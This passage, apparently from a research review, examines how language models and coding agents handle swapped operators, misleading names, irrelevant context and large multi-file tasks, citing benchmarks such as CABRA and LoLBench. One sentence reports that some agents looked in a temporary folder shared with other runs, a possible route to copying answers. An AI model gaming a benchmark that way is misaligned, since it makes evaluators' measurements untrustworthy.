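For every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols hurt performance more than replacing them with strange ones. In both cases, the prompt contained all the rules the model needed. A model has little except the rule to guide it when a symbol is unfamiliar, but a swapped `+` also triggers a strong habit that gives the wrong answer.

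The gap probably overstates the effect of the symbols themselves. A program in unfamiliar symbols still computes what the original did, so a model that recognises a well-known algorithm can use that to work out the answer. Swapping the operators turns the program into a different one that the model has never seen. The results also depended on which of two notations the researchers used to write the rules. In the notation not shown in the table, which breaks execution into smaller steps, QwQ 32B fell from 98% to 7% with swapped symbols, while o3-mini fell only to 63%.

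Gemini 2.5 Pro followed redefined operators almost perfectly in short programs, but not in longer ones. On 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with standard rules, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped ones. Newer models would probably do better, but Thimmaiah and colleagues didn't test any.

It's less clear what this means for a class like `Money`. Thimmaiah and colleagues use a Python class whose `+` subtracts as an example of operator overloading, but they ran their tests only in the C-like language. Programmers rarely reverse a dozen operators at once. They more often keep an operator's general meaning and change a detail, as `Money` does by rounding. A model might handle such a change more easily than a reversal, or it might be more likely to miss it. Sometimes a model's expectations help. Python's standard `pathlib` library uses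 `/` to join folder names, and this is common enough in public code that a model will usually interpret it correctly without seeing the definition.

### Names create expectations too

Names like `close` and `SavingsAccount` suggest what a method or class does. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models rely on such names by replacing them with uninformative ones without changing the program's behaviour. When models summarised Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, the renaming reduced accuracy on whole classes from 87.3% to 58.7% for GPT-4o, 86.2% to 66.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 87.2% to 72.1% for Qwen3-Coder 480B, and 87.7% to 76.7% for DeepSeek V3. In one example, GPT-4o correctly described a class as a Minesweeper game, but after the renaming it only listed updates to a grid.

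"Accuracy" here is a rough measure, a score that GPT-4o itself gave each summary by comparing it with a reference. Some of the drop is also unavoidable, because even a careful human reader might not recognise the game if nothing in the code contains the word "Minesweeper". On competition programs, where variables already have names like `a` and `n`, the scores changed by about 5 points or less.

Predicting what code returns is a fairer test because the names don't affect the answer, and the effects there were smaller and less consistent. On 37 complex classes, replacing names with placeholders such as `var1` lowered GPT-4o's score from 76.6% to 70.2% but raised Llama 4 Maverick's from 81.1% to 83.4%. Actively misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that sums, lowered GPT-4o's score to 71.1% but DeepSeek V3's only from 90.0% to 88.8%. Names that look almost identical, such as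 long strings of similar characters, lowered DeepSeek V3's score much more, to 69.3%. It more likely confused the variables with each other than expected the wrong behaviour.

Le and colleagues also found that names can trigger memorised answers. They changed the inputs to the competition programs and counted how often models still gave the output for the old input. GPT-4o did so in 13 programs with the original names, but in only 2 with misleading names.

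Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions using names from unrelated code. Models' answers often shifted towards what the false names suggested, and neither different prompts nor fine-tuning got rid of the effect. It was smaller when the model could work out the answer from nearby code without the name. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern fits the `settle` example, where nothing near `account.close()` shows which class the account belongs to, so a model has to rely mostly on the names.

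### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary inheritance depth or the use of overloaded operators while keeping the task the same. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) write that they know of no earlier work that held the agent and the task fixed and varied the codebase. The repositories they pair differ in tidiness but share the same architecture, so their study doesn't test inheritance either.

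The usual claims on this subject rest on much weaker comparisons. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, concludes that models still struggle with classes and inheritance. Its sample errors include a wrong class name from StarCoder2 and a skeleton with no working code from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A small model could make either mistake in a program without inheritance.

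The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. For overloading, researchers could write the same program once with `a + b` and once with `a.add_and_round(b)`, then give models the same bug to fix in both. For inheritance, they could place the same method one, two or four classes above the object that uses it, or replace the classes with one function that checks the account type. They could give every version both to a model that answers once with all the files in its prompt and to an agent that has to find the files itself. Comparing the two would help show whether errors come from wrong assumptions about what the code does or from failing to find the relevant code.

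### Do types, language servers or a class hierarchy help?

Type annotations in Python state what type a value should have. With them, the first line of `settle` becomes `def settle(account: Account, refund: Money) -> Money:`. The file then normally needs to import `Account` and `Money`, which gives a model two files to open. This should help with `+`, since `Money` leads straight to the method that runs. It could mislead the model about `close`, because the annotation points to `Account`, whose version of the method doesn't run. Opus 4.6 made this mistake in the Apktool example, where the code did declare a type.

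No study seems to have tested the effect of type annotations directly. The TraceEval scores allow a rough comparison, since Java requires programmers to declare types and Python doesn't, but they are weak evidence because the programs differ between the two languages. Opus 4.6 did better in Python (79.1% against 74.9%), while DeepSeek-v3.2 did better in Java (69.3% against 63.1%).

A language server is a program that analyses a project and finds information about it, such as where a function is defined. Code editors use one for their "go to definition" command. *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) describes giving agents the same lookups as tools, including ones for references and type hierarchies, alongside text search.

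In Xu's tests, the benefit of replacing text search with a language server depended on whether names collided, not on the programming language. With Claude Opus 4.8 on the Python library Requests, the language server raised precision from 76% to 100%, but recall stayed at about two thirds and token use rose by 19%. On Hono, where names collide, it raised F1 from 45% to 70% and cut token use by 12%. On a TypeScript library with distinctive names, it didn't change accuracy.

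Xu used pyright both as the language server and to produce the answer key, which makes the perfect precision on Requests less impressive. Calls that pyright can't resolve would be missing from both the server's results and the key. Dynamic dispatch is a likely source of such calls, and Xu lists it among the cases that no single server query covers. In `billing.py`, a server often can't tell what type `account` is without annotations, but with them "go to definition" leads to the `close` in `Account`.

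The other option is to show the model the class hierarchy directly. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) blanked out one Python file at a time in recent public repositories and had models rebuild it from the rest of the code. Some agents also got a toolkit based on a graph of the repository. For the missing file, the toolkit showed which code calls it, the parents and siblings of its classes, neighbouring files with their shared imports, and files with a similar structure. The agents could also query the graph themselves and check their syntax. The table gives the share of the 366 files that passed every test.

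| Model | All the code in one prompt | Agent | Agent with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 21.8% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 25.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 33.4% | 31.2% | 38.8% |

The toolkit helped all three models, and GPT-5 Mini with the toolkit scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-5 given all the code in one prompt (37.6%). Hong and colleagues didn't test the class hierarchy separately from the other information, so its contribution is unknown. They attribute most of the gain to showing agents the callers, though their evidence for this is mixed. Agents without the toolkit passed more tests when they had opened more of the calling files, but only on the second-hardest quarter of the tasks. Across all tasks, the correlation was close to zero.

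For `settle`, at least, the callers would be more useful to the model than the class hierarchy. The hierarchy would show that `SavingsAccount` is a kind of `Account`, so there may be more than one `close`. Only the calling code shows that this account is a savings account.

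## How much harm does irrelevant code in the prompt do?

Suppose a model needs 2,000 tokens of code to fix a bug. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the signal ratio is 20%. If a retrieval tool adds more files as a precaution and the prompt grows to 30,000 tokens, the ratio falls to about 7%. A single-shot model has to work with the whole prompt. The harm from the other 28,000 tokens depends mostly on what they contain.

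### How the needed code loses attention

Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each earlier token affects the next one. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score, raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of that score to get a weight, and divides each weight by the total so that the shares add up to 100%. A token that scores 5 points higher than another gets about 150 times the weight. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) applies this to the text that holds the answer. That text's share of attention is its weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weight of everything else.

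Every added token increases the total weight, but code that resembles the needed code scores high and increases it much faster. The table below uses made-up weights of 100 for all the needed code combined and 0.005 for each unrelated token, but the arithmetic is the same as in a real attention head.

| Prompt | Weight of the other text | Share left for the needed code |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, 8,000 of them unrelated | 40 | 71% |
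| 30,000 tokens, 28,000 of them unrelated | 140 | 42% |
| 10,000 tokens, with 6,000 unrelated and a 2,000-token near-copy of the needed code | 130 | 43% |

One near-copy does about as much damage here as 20,000 unrelated tokens. Real models have many attention heads in many layers, so there is no single share of attention, and a smaller share doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Liu measured the share in five small open models, using the eight heads that attended most to the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance barely suffered until the share fell to about 35%, then dropped steeply. Across 126,473 trials, the share explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model, while prompt length explained 2–8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so these are correlations.

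### Does length do harm by itself?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues argue that the length of a prompt reduces accuracy by itself. They hid the extra tokens from the model's attention but numbered the remaining tokens as if the hidden ones were there. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

Liu repeated the procedure on a simpler task and added a comparison in which the model could see the filler. The prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the code. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence around it, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–99% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler, accuracy fell to 48–54%. Such long gaps in the numbering don't occur in training, so they probably cause much of the loss that Du and colleagues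 attributed to length.

Copying a number is about the easiest task for a model, though, and the type of filler matters on harder tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of neutral text lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%.

### Position and context rot

The position of the needed text can matter too. According to Greyling's *LLM Context Rot*, the 2023 study that coined the phrase "Lost in the Middle" found that models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the prompt and considerably worse when it was in the middle.

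The term context rot comes from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, by hiding a fact in long text made up of essays or research papers and asking about it. All the models got worse as the text got longer. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, lowered the scores further, and four lowered them more. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. Chroma tried 11 positions for the fact and found no notable difference between them.

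In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past chats, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or just the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer when given the full history. For a coding tool, declining is less dangerous than giving a confident wrong answer, which the GPT models did more often when distractors were present.

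Chroma sells retrieval software, and Greyling points out that the company benefits if long prompts work badly. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, who wrote the report, are a Chroma researcher, a co-founder and the chief executive. But they published their code, and Liu, who has no such stake, also found that competing text does far more damage than filler.

### What has changed in 2026

The strongest models can now almost always find a stated fact in a long prompt. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on prompts of 512,000 tokens, and their fact-finding scores were close to the maximum. They did much worse on state tracking, where the answer isn't written anywhere and the model has to work it out by applying a long series of changes. Several scored no better than a naive baseline when they had to follow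 balls under swapped cups or count coins moving between piles.

Two of the state-tracking tasks use real code. In one, the model sees some files and then a series of commits (saved sets of changes), and has to write out three to five lines as they stand after the last commit. In the other, the model has to find two commits that edit the same lines and are in the wrong order. Averaged over the state-tracking tasks, scores fell steadily as prompts grew. But a longer prompt in these tasks contains more changes to apply, so the model has more work to do as well as more text to read. An agent would also normally write code to solve such tasks, but Yen and colleagues told the models not to.

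Some weaknesses found in the older studies persist. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still made the least use of evidence near the middle of the prompt, even in prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 11 models fell by an average of 23.9 points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and fell most on questions that required combining several documents.

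A large context window can still help. In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents running on Opus 4.8 for up to 12 hours scored about 4 to 6 points higher with a one-million-token window than with a 200,000-token one.

### Long prompts full of code

Irrelevant text does little harm when the programming task is self-contained. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested two models on competitive programming problems, with and without a long extra input. The extra input lowered accuracy from 87% to 85% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 89% to 88% for gpt-oss-120b. The models also used 24% and 33% fewer reasoning tokens, respectively. However, a problem statement at the end of a long prompt is easy to recognise, and the models didn't need to find anything in the rest.

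Questions about a large codebase are harder in this respect. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) placed the snippet that answers a question at the start, middle or end of a prompt full of unrelated code. The table shows accuracy at 128,000 tokens when models had to write their own answers, which another model graded.

| Model | Language | Snippet at the start | Middle | End |
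|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Java | 52.6% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | COBOL | 40.0% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Granite-4-8B | Java | 39.5% | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| Granite-4-8B | COBOL | 20.0% | 32.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking | Java | 62.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-thinking | COBOL | 69.3% | 65.3% | 70.7% |

Llama and Granite did best when the snippet came last and worst when it came first, not when it was in the middle. Position made almost no difference to the Qwen model, which reasons before it answers. The effect of position was strongest in COBOL, an old business language that probably makes up a small part of the training data. The sample is small, with 114 Java questions and, judging from the percentages, 75 COBOL questions at this length.

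Maharaj and colleagues also moved an irrelevant snippet around while keeping the relevant one in place, which changed most scores by only a few points. They conclude that irrelevant code makes models brittle, but this experiment can't show how much harm the snippet did because it had no matching run without the snippet.

### How many pieces of code to add

The ASE 2025 Context Collection Challenge, a competition run by the software company JetBrains, tested the amount of context more directly. Entrants chose which code from a repository to show three fixed models, which then filled a gap in a file. *Beyond More Context* (Yusuf, Caumartin and Costa, 2025) describes an entry that finished third in Python and tied for third in Kotlin. The entry split files into chunks, such as classes or functions, ranked the chunks by the words they shared with the code around the gap, and added the top few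 to the prompt. The table gives its Python results on the practice set of 47 repositories. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how many short runs of characters the completion shares with the original code.

| Code added to the prompt | Average | Mellum 4B | Codestral 22B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Top 3 chunks | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
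| Top 5 chunks | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Top 10 chunks | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Top 15 chunks | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 chunks | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Five chunks gave the best results, and 20 still gave better results than none on average. About two thirds of the drop from 5 to 20 chunks comes from Mellum, whose 8,192-token context window was about half the size of the other models'. The competition software cut overlong prompts from the left, where the best-ranked code was placed by default, so Mellum may have done worse because it lost the best chunks rather than because the worse ones distracted it.

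The same cut makes the results on order harder to interpret. Putting the best-ranked file last, closest to the gap, raised the Python score for three files from 0.62 to 0.64. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that the order might not matter if everything fitted in the window. The scores also measure how closely the generated code resembles the original, and code that looks different can still work.

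Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *MRCoder*, found the same rise and fall when they tested code from a 7-billion-parameter model. Too little code is also a risk. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) compared 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of code from other files and recommends at least 4,096.

### Which code helps and which gets in the way

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, compared kinds of context instead of amounts. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to write functions for real repositories and gave them every combination of three things:

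- the code that comes before the function in the same file
- the functions in the repository that the correct answer calls (its APIs)
- the five snippets in the repository most similar to the correct answer

The last two are oracle context. The table shows the share of tasks solved at the first attempt on two benchmarks, RepoExec and CoderEval.

| Context | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval |
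|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Similar code | 16.9% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| APIs | 25.6% | 25.7% | 26.2% | 22.6% |
| Same file | 29.0% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Same file and APIs | 37.8% | 36.5% | 38.6% | 25.2% |
| All three | 29.9% | 19.6% | 32.7% | 22.2% |

The same-file code and the APIs helped in every column, and together they worked best. Adding similar code to both lowered every score, in the worst case from 36.5% to 19.6%, almost as low as with no context. Gu and colleagues think the similar snippets misled the models because a repository often has no function that does nearly the same job, so the closest match does something else.

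Prompt length may have contributed. A model solved some tasks when given only the APIs but failed them when the same-file code was added, and those tasks had much longer prompts. Gu and colleagues didn't test an equal amount of unrelated code, so their results don't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of length.

Both models are now old, and in *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that similar code helped newer models much more. Their benchmark has 2,324 function-writing tasks in five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 48.8% of them from a description of the function alone and 71.7% with RepoCoder, a method that retrieves similar code, has the model write a draft and then uses the draft to search again. In Gu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini scored lower on CoderEval with RepoCoder (14.4%) than with no context (18.3%).

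Stronger models may be better at ignoring a misleading example, but the tasks also differ. With RepoCoder, the share of GPT-5.4's functions that compiled rose from 63.5% to 85.4%, so much of the benefit probably came from seeing which names and types the project uses. Even loosely related code can show those. RepoCoder used about ten times as many tokens and cost $370 instead of $46. More context didn't guarantee a gain, since another retrieval method, AlignCoder, used 3.5 times as many tokens as the plain prompt and solved only 50.3%.

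Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of related code in the same file. On 1,891 tasks, models wrote either one function from its description or the whole file. In the second case, the researchers extracted the same function and tested it. Scores were higher when models wrote the whole file, rising from 50.1% to 55.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 40.2% to 51.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues credit the surrounding context, but the task also changed. A model that writes the whole file also writes the function's neighbours, and it may do better because it can design them to fit together.

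### Which kind of noise does the most harm?

In the login bug example, the model needs to know what `rotate` in `tokens.ts` does. The prompt could also contain a file that draws a colour picker, a function called `rotateLogs` that archives old log files, or last year's version of `rotate`, which cancels the old credential before saving the new one. The old version is probably the most dangerous, because it gives the model wrong information about what `rotate` does.

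Liu's experiment supports this ranking. Some of the competing sentences gave a code for a different word, such as "the secret code of the lamp", and did little harm. Others gave a second code for the river. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97–100% of the time without a second code for the river and 25–52% of the time with at least one.

These numbers overstate the danger for real code, because Liu's prompts didn't mark which of the two codes was correct. Even a perfect reader could only guess, and would be right half the time. Real code usually offers clues, such as a folder called `legacy` or an import line that points to the current file. Retrieval can remove those clues, as when Yusuf and colleagues left import lines out of their chunks to reduce noise.

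In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare kinds of noise by putting different sentences before "The capital of Germany is", which a model can complete from memory, and recording how the model's raw score for "Berlin" changes.

| Text placed in front | Kind of context | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Correct answer | +4.8 |
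| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related example | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Unrelated sentence | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Longer unrelated sentence | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Wrong answer | −2.6 |

The wrong answer did the most harm, but the longer unrelated sentence came close. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth. Liu found that filler does almost no harm, but that filler was random or repetitive, and here too a random word had almost no effect. Chroma likewise found that models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Unrelated source files are coherent text, so tests with random filler may understate the harm they do. Kukreja and colleagues used open models released between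 2019 and 2024. Also, a lower score for the right word doesn't always change the answer.

Lookalikes such as `rotateLogs` fall somewhere in between. Gu and colleagues measured large losses from them, but only with older models, and RepoCoder's results with GPT-5.4 show that similar code can also help a lot. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tested models on questions about repositories, identifies material that looks relevant but isn't as a particular risk. There is less evidence on unrelated files in real repositories. In RepoReasoner, random files from the same project led models to list more wrong files but caused them to miss few of the right ones.

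No study here tests how well a 2026 model fixes a bug when the prompt contains both an outdated function and the current one. The closest is the LEAPS task with files and commits, where every line that a later commit replaces stays in the prompt alongside the current one. The commits show the model which version is newer, information it would lack if a search returned two versions of `rotate` without their dates or file paths.

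## Do agents that can search and run code still have these difficulties?

Most of the studies so far gave a model one fixed prompt, and an agent with tools may avoid many of the same mistakes. Balepur and colleagues tested this by giving the same programming tasks to models with and without tools. Their benchmark, CABRA (October 2026), uses synthetic programs, so they could increase one feature of a task while keeping the rest the same.

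### Four ways to make a task bigger

CABRA builds each program from a random call graph. Every function does a small calculation on its input or combines the results of the functions it calls. Some programs work on numbers, some on text and some on arrays. The model then has to do one of five jobs:

- delete the functions that the program never reaches
- add a parameter to a function and pass it down to everything that function calls
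- pass a new return value up through every function that depends on it
- replace several calls to a slow function with one call higher up the chain
- replace several identical calls with one call further down the chain

Each job varies in size from 5 to 200 along four dimensions. The instruction list doesn't work with the deletion job, but every other combination has 20 programs for each size and type of data, for a total of 6,840 tasks.

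| What grows | What it tests | Rest of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Functions to edit | Carrying a change through a call chain | 25 functions to leave alone |
| Functions to leave alone | Finding the right code among distractors | 25 functions to edit |
| Steps in a loop that decides which code runs | Working out a value that exists only at run time | 10 functions of each kind |
| Extra instructions | Following many rules at once | 10 functions of each kind |

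An answer passes only if every function returns the right output on 50 random inputs and the edit follows the rules of the job.

Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had to rewrite the whole program in one attempt, without tools. Their accuracy fell as the tasks grew in any of the four directions. Six agents, built on two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did the same tasks in GitHub Copilot's harness. Their accuracy was often close to 100% and hardly changed as the tasks grew, except with long lists of instructions. At 200 instructions, every agent except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse.

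GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini were tested both with and without tools, so the tools explain the difference between the two groups. Both models got worse as tasks grew when they had no tools, but held steady with them, except on the instruction lists. On the largest tasks in the other three directions, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools beat the stronger GPT-5.5 without them.

The plain models' decline probably comes from errors that add up, as they can along a call chain. Context rot is a less likely cause because the prompts averaged only about 3,500 tokens. If each edit has a 99% chance of being right, the same formula gives only a 13% chance that all 200 are right. An agent can write one script that makes all 200 edits, and then only the script has to be right.

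### How a script gets around the problem

In the run-time tasks, a function called `check` decides which of two identical-looking blocks of code runs, and the model may edit only that block. `check` starts with a number `x`. If `x` is even, the function halves it. Otherwise, it multiplies `x` by `a` and adds `b`. It repeats this for a set number of steps, then reports whether the result is even or odd. A model without tools has to do up to 200 rounds of arithmetic in its reasoning, and one mistake can lead it to edit the wrong block.

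An agent can run the function instead. Balepur and colleagues found that agents did this with Python's `exec`, which runs a piece of text as code. A script of that kind might look like this:

```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(open("solution.py").read())
for node in tree.body:
    if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef) and node.name == "check":
        exec(ast.unparse(node))

print(check(7, 3, 1, 0, 200))
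```

Python's `ast` module parses the source code into a tree. The loop finds `check` among the functions and runs only its definition, because running the whole file would usually fail: most of the programs import a library that doesn't exist yet. The last line then calls `check` with `x` = 7, `a` = 3 and `b` = 1 to test whether the number is even after 200 steps. A script to test 5 steps would be the same length. The 7 becomes 22, then 11, then 34, and after 200 steps it is 4, so the script prints `True`.

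The agents handled the other directions similarly, using `grep`, a text search program, to find functions among the distractors and `ast` scripts to carry a change through the call chain. Long instruction lists are harder to handle this way because each instruction is a separate sentence with its own details, such as a check that one value isn't 30 or a comment with exact wording, and the agent has to translate each one into code.

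This reliability costs money. Across the whole study, the bill for GPT-5.5 was $1,440 as a plain model and $3,042 as an agent. Its output was about the same size, but its input rose from 25 million tokens to 1.4 billion, much of it from the cache. When a program had more functions, whether to edit or to leave alone, agents used more tokens to read and analyse code, but no more to edit it.

Some agents looked in a temporary folder shared with other runs, which could have let them copy answers. Balepur and colleagues therefore repeated part of the study in closed containers, and the results held.

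### Merging two classes

Because reading and analysis grew with size, Balepur and colleagues designed a task that needs a lot of both but little editing. The agent gets two classes that do nearly the same calculation and has to move everything they share into a parent class. The small example below shows the same kind of task.

```python
class CalculateA(Calculate):
    def compute(self, x, y):
        p = 3 * x
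        q = p + y
        return q - 2 * x

class CalculateB(Calculate):
    def compute(self, m, n):
        k = n + m + m + m
        return k - 3 * m
```

The line `k = n + m + m + m` does the same calculation as the first two lines of `CalculateA`, with different names and in a different order. Only the last step differs: `CalculateA` subtracts twice the first input, and `CalculateB` subtracts three times that input. The best answer moves the shared sum into `Calculate` and leaves one line in each class.

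The real tasks have 5 to 200 lines per class, with 50 tasks at each size. Text search is little help, since matching lines may have no words in common. Comparing the values that the lines produce isn't enough either, because if line 3 differs, everything the program computes from it differs too, even where the later code is the same. At 200 lines per class, there are 40,000 pairs of lines that might match.

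Agents got worse at this task as the classes grew, and most models without tools did not score above 50% at any size. Opus 4.7, the strongest agent, solved almost everything at 50 lines, so the researchers had to study its mistakes at 200 lines.

To find the cause, they switched off one disguise at a time, and all six agents improved most when matching variables kept the same names. This fits the earlier finding that models rely on names to work out what code does. Splitting one line into several and writing `3 * m` as `m + m + m` also caused trouble, mainly for the Gemini models and for Opus 4.7 on the longer classes.

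Although accuracy fell, the merged program still returned the right results in more than 90% of cases. Most answers failed because the agent missed that two pieces of code were equivalent and left too much in the separate classes, so a developer would get working code with some duplication. Accuracy rose a lot when the prompt told the agent that exactly one line differed. This suggests that part of the problem is knowing how long to keep looking, which a better prompt can partly fix.

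### Every program was one file

CABRA's results provide little evidence about code spread over several files, because every program in it is a single file called `solution.py`. The agents never had to follow an import to another file or choose which of 3,000 files to open.

Agents that can write scripts coped with deep call chains and up to 200 distractor functions, as long as everything was in one place. When a task has 200 functions to edit, the generator arranges them in 11 to 18 levels. The function names probably helped. Each function in the sample programs has a short, unique name and only one definition, so a search finds the right line. Unique names would probably make a search across many files easy too. Names that many classes share, like `close`, would make it harder, and the five editing jobs include no inheritance.

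### What predicts failure on real bugs

Balepur and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real projects. They took published logs of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working on SWE-bench Verified, and used a small model to label every tool call as reading, analysing, searching, editing, testing or something else. Success had a correlation of −0.20 with the number of reading and analysing calls and −0.16 with the number of lines edited.

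Both correlations are weak. Judging by their squares, the reading and analysing calls account for 4% of the variation in success and the lines edited account for 2.5%. The difference is small and may not hold for other agents. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which presents an agent built on open-weight models, reports a correlation of −0.197 between lines changed and success on the same benchmark. That agent solved 81.7% of tasks when its patch had at most 4 lines and 41.7% when it had more than 100. The overall correlation stays low partly because most patches are short.

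A high reading count may also be partly a result of being stuck, because an agent that can't find the cause of a bug keeps opening files. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks that developers rated as harder took more of everything, including edits, reading and tests, so it is difficult to tell which of them causes the failures.

The number of files edited predicted even less. In a regression that accounted for which model did the work, the reading and analysing count improved the prediction about 12 times as much as the number of files did. SWE-bench Verified is poorly suited to detecting an effect of the number of files, though, because 429 of its 500 human fixes change only one file.

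### Success falls as more files change

Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the logs of ten agents, most of them running on Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4, or on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Pass rates fell as the number of files the agent changed rose, steeply for the older models and more gently for the newer ones. Oderinwale calls the link weak and suggests that fixes in few files are often simpler. The count also includes files the agent chose to change, so editing the wrong files raises it.

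Other benchmarks show a similar pattern when they count the files in the human fix. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), agents solved fewer than 10% of the tasks whose fix touched three or more files or more than 100 lines, and none whose fix touched seven or more files. A few months later, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 solved more than 10% of tasks even when the fix covered ten or more files, while open-weight models solved almost none of these. Only 20 to 30 tasks had fixes that large, and the two benchmarks use different projects, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved.

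The number of files seems to matter less when agents improve the quality of code without changing what it does. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), agents improved style, error handling and logic less when the work covered several files instead of one, but the differences were at most 1.7 points, and agents sometimes improved documentation more.

### Whole features in very large systems

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test of this kind. It collects 100 proposals for new features in 29 large projects, such as the Python interpreter and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. The proposals average about 5,000 words and describe what the feature should do, but rarely which code to change. The average project has 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers' own implementation of a proposal changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The agents had up to six hours per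 task.

The researchers combined six models with five harnesses, which gave 28 working agents. The best agent solved 14% of the tasks, and the average agent solved 3.4%. Two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, reached 14% with Opus 5, at average costs of $15.30 and $43.60 per task.

While building their first solution, agents spent 60% of their turns on finding code (localisation). Peng and colleagues also used fixed rules and an AI judge to sort the failures by cause, and assigned about a third of the blame to localisation and just over a quarter to editing. In nearly all the localisation failures, the agent had changed some of the right modules and missed others.

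In LoLBench, agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, depending on the agent, but edited only 37% to 65% of them. *ContextBench* (2026) likewise found that agents often open the relevant code and then don't use it in their patch. Some of the gap in LoLBench may be harmless, because a correct solution can change different files from the ones the developers changed.

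Peng and colleagues then gave three agents the list of files in the developers' solution and a description of its interfaces.

| Agent | Solved with the proposal alone | Solved with the file list and interfaces added |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

These large gains don't come only from easier localisation. The added text also specifies how to divide the new feature into files and functions, a design decision the agent would otherwise have to make. Even with this help, the best agent failed on two thirds of the tasks. Agents still had to write thousands of lines of code that worked together.

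### Why bigger tasks don't settle the question

Like FeatureBench, these benchmarks cannot show how much harm comes from the way developers divided the code, because changes to more files usually need more code. Teams also tend to use more files when a system does more, so the number of files partly measures how complicated the job is.

*SWE-sweep* (2026) required agents to find bugs as well as fix them. The best success rates fell from 13.4% in projects with under 100,000 lines to 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. But the best agent also did much worse in projects with many bugs to find, solving 14.9% where there were fewer than 25 and 2.2% where there were at least 75. Larger projects may contain more bugs, which could explain their lower rates.

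Isolating code organisation takes a controlled comparison like that of Trivedi and Schmitt. Among the studies of hard tasks, WitnessGym comes closest to one.

### The same kind of bug in more complicated surroundings

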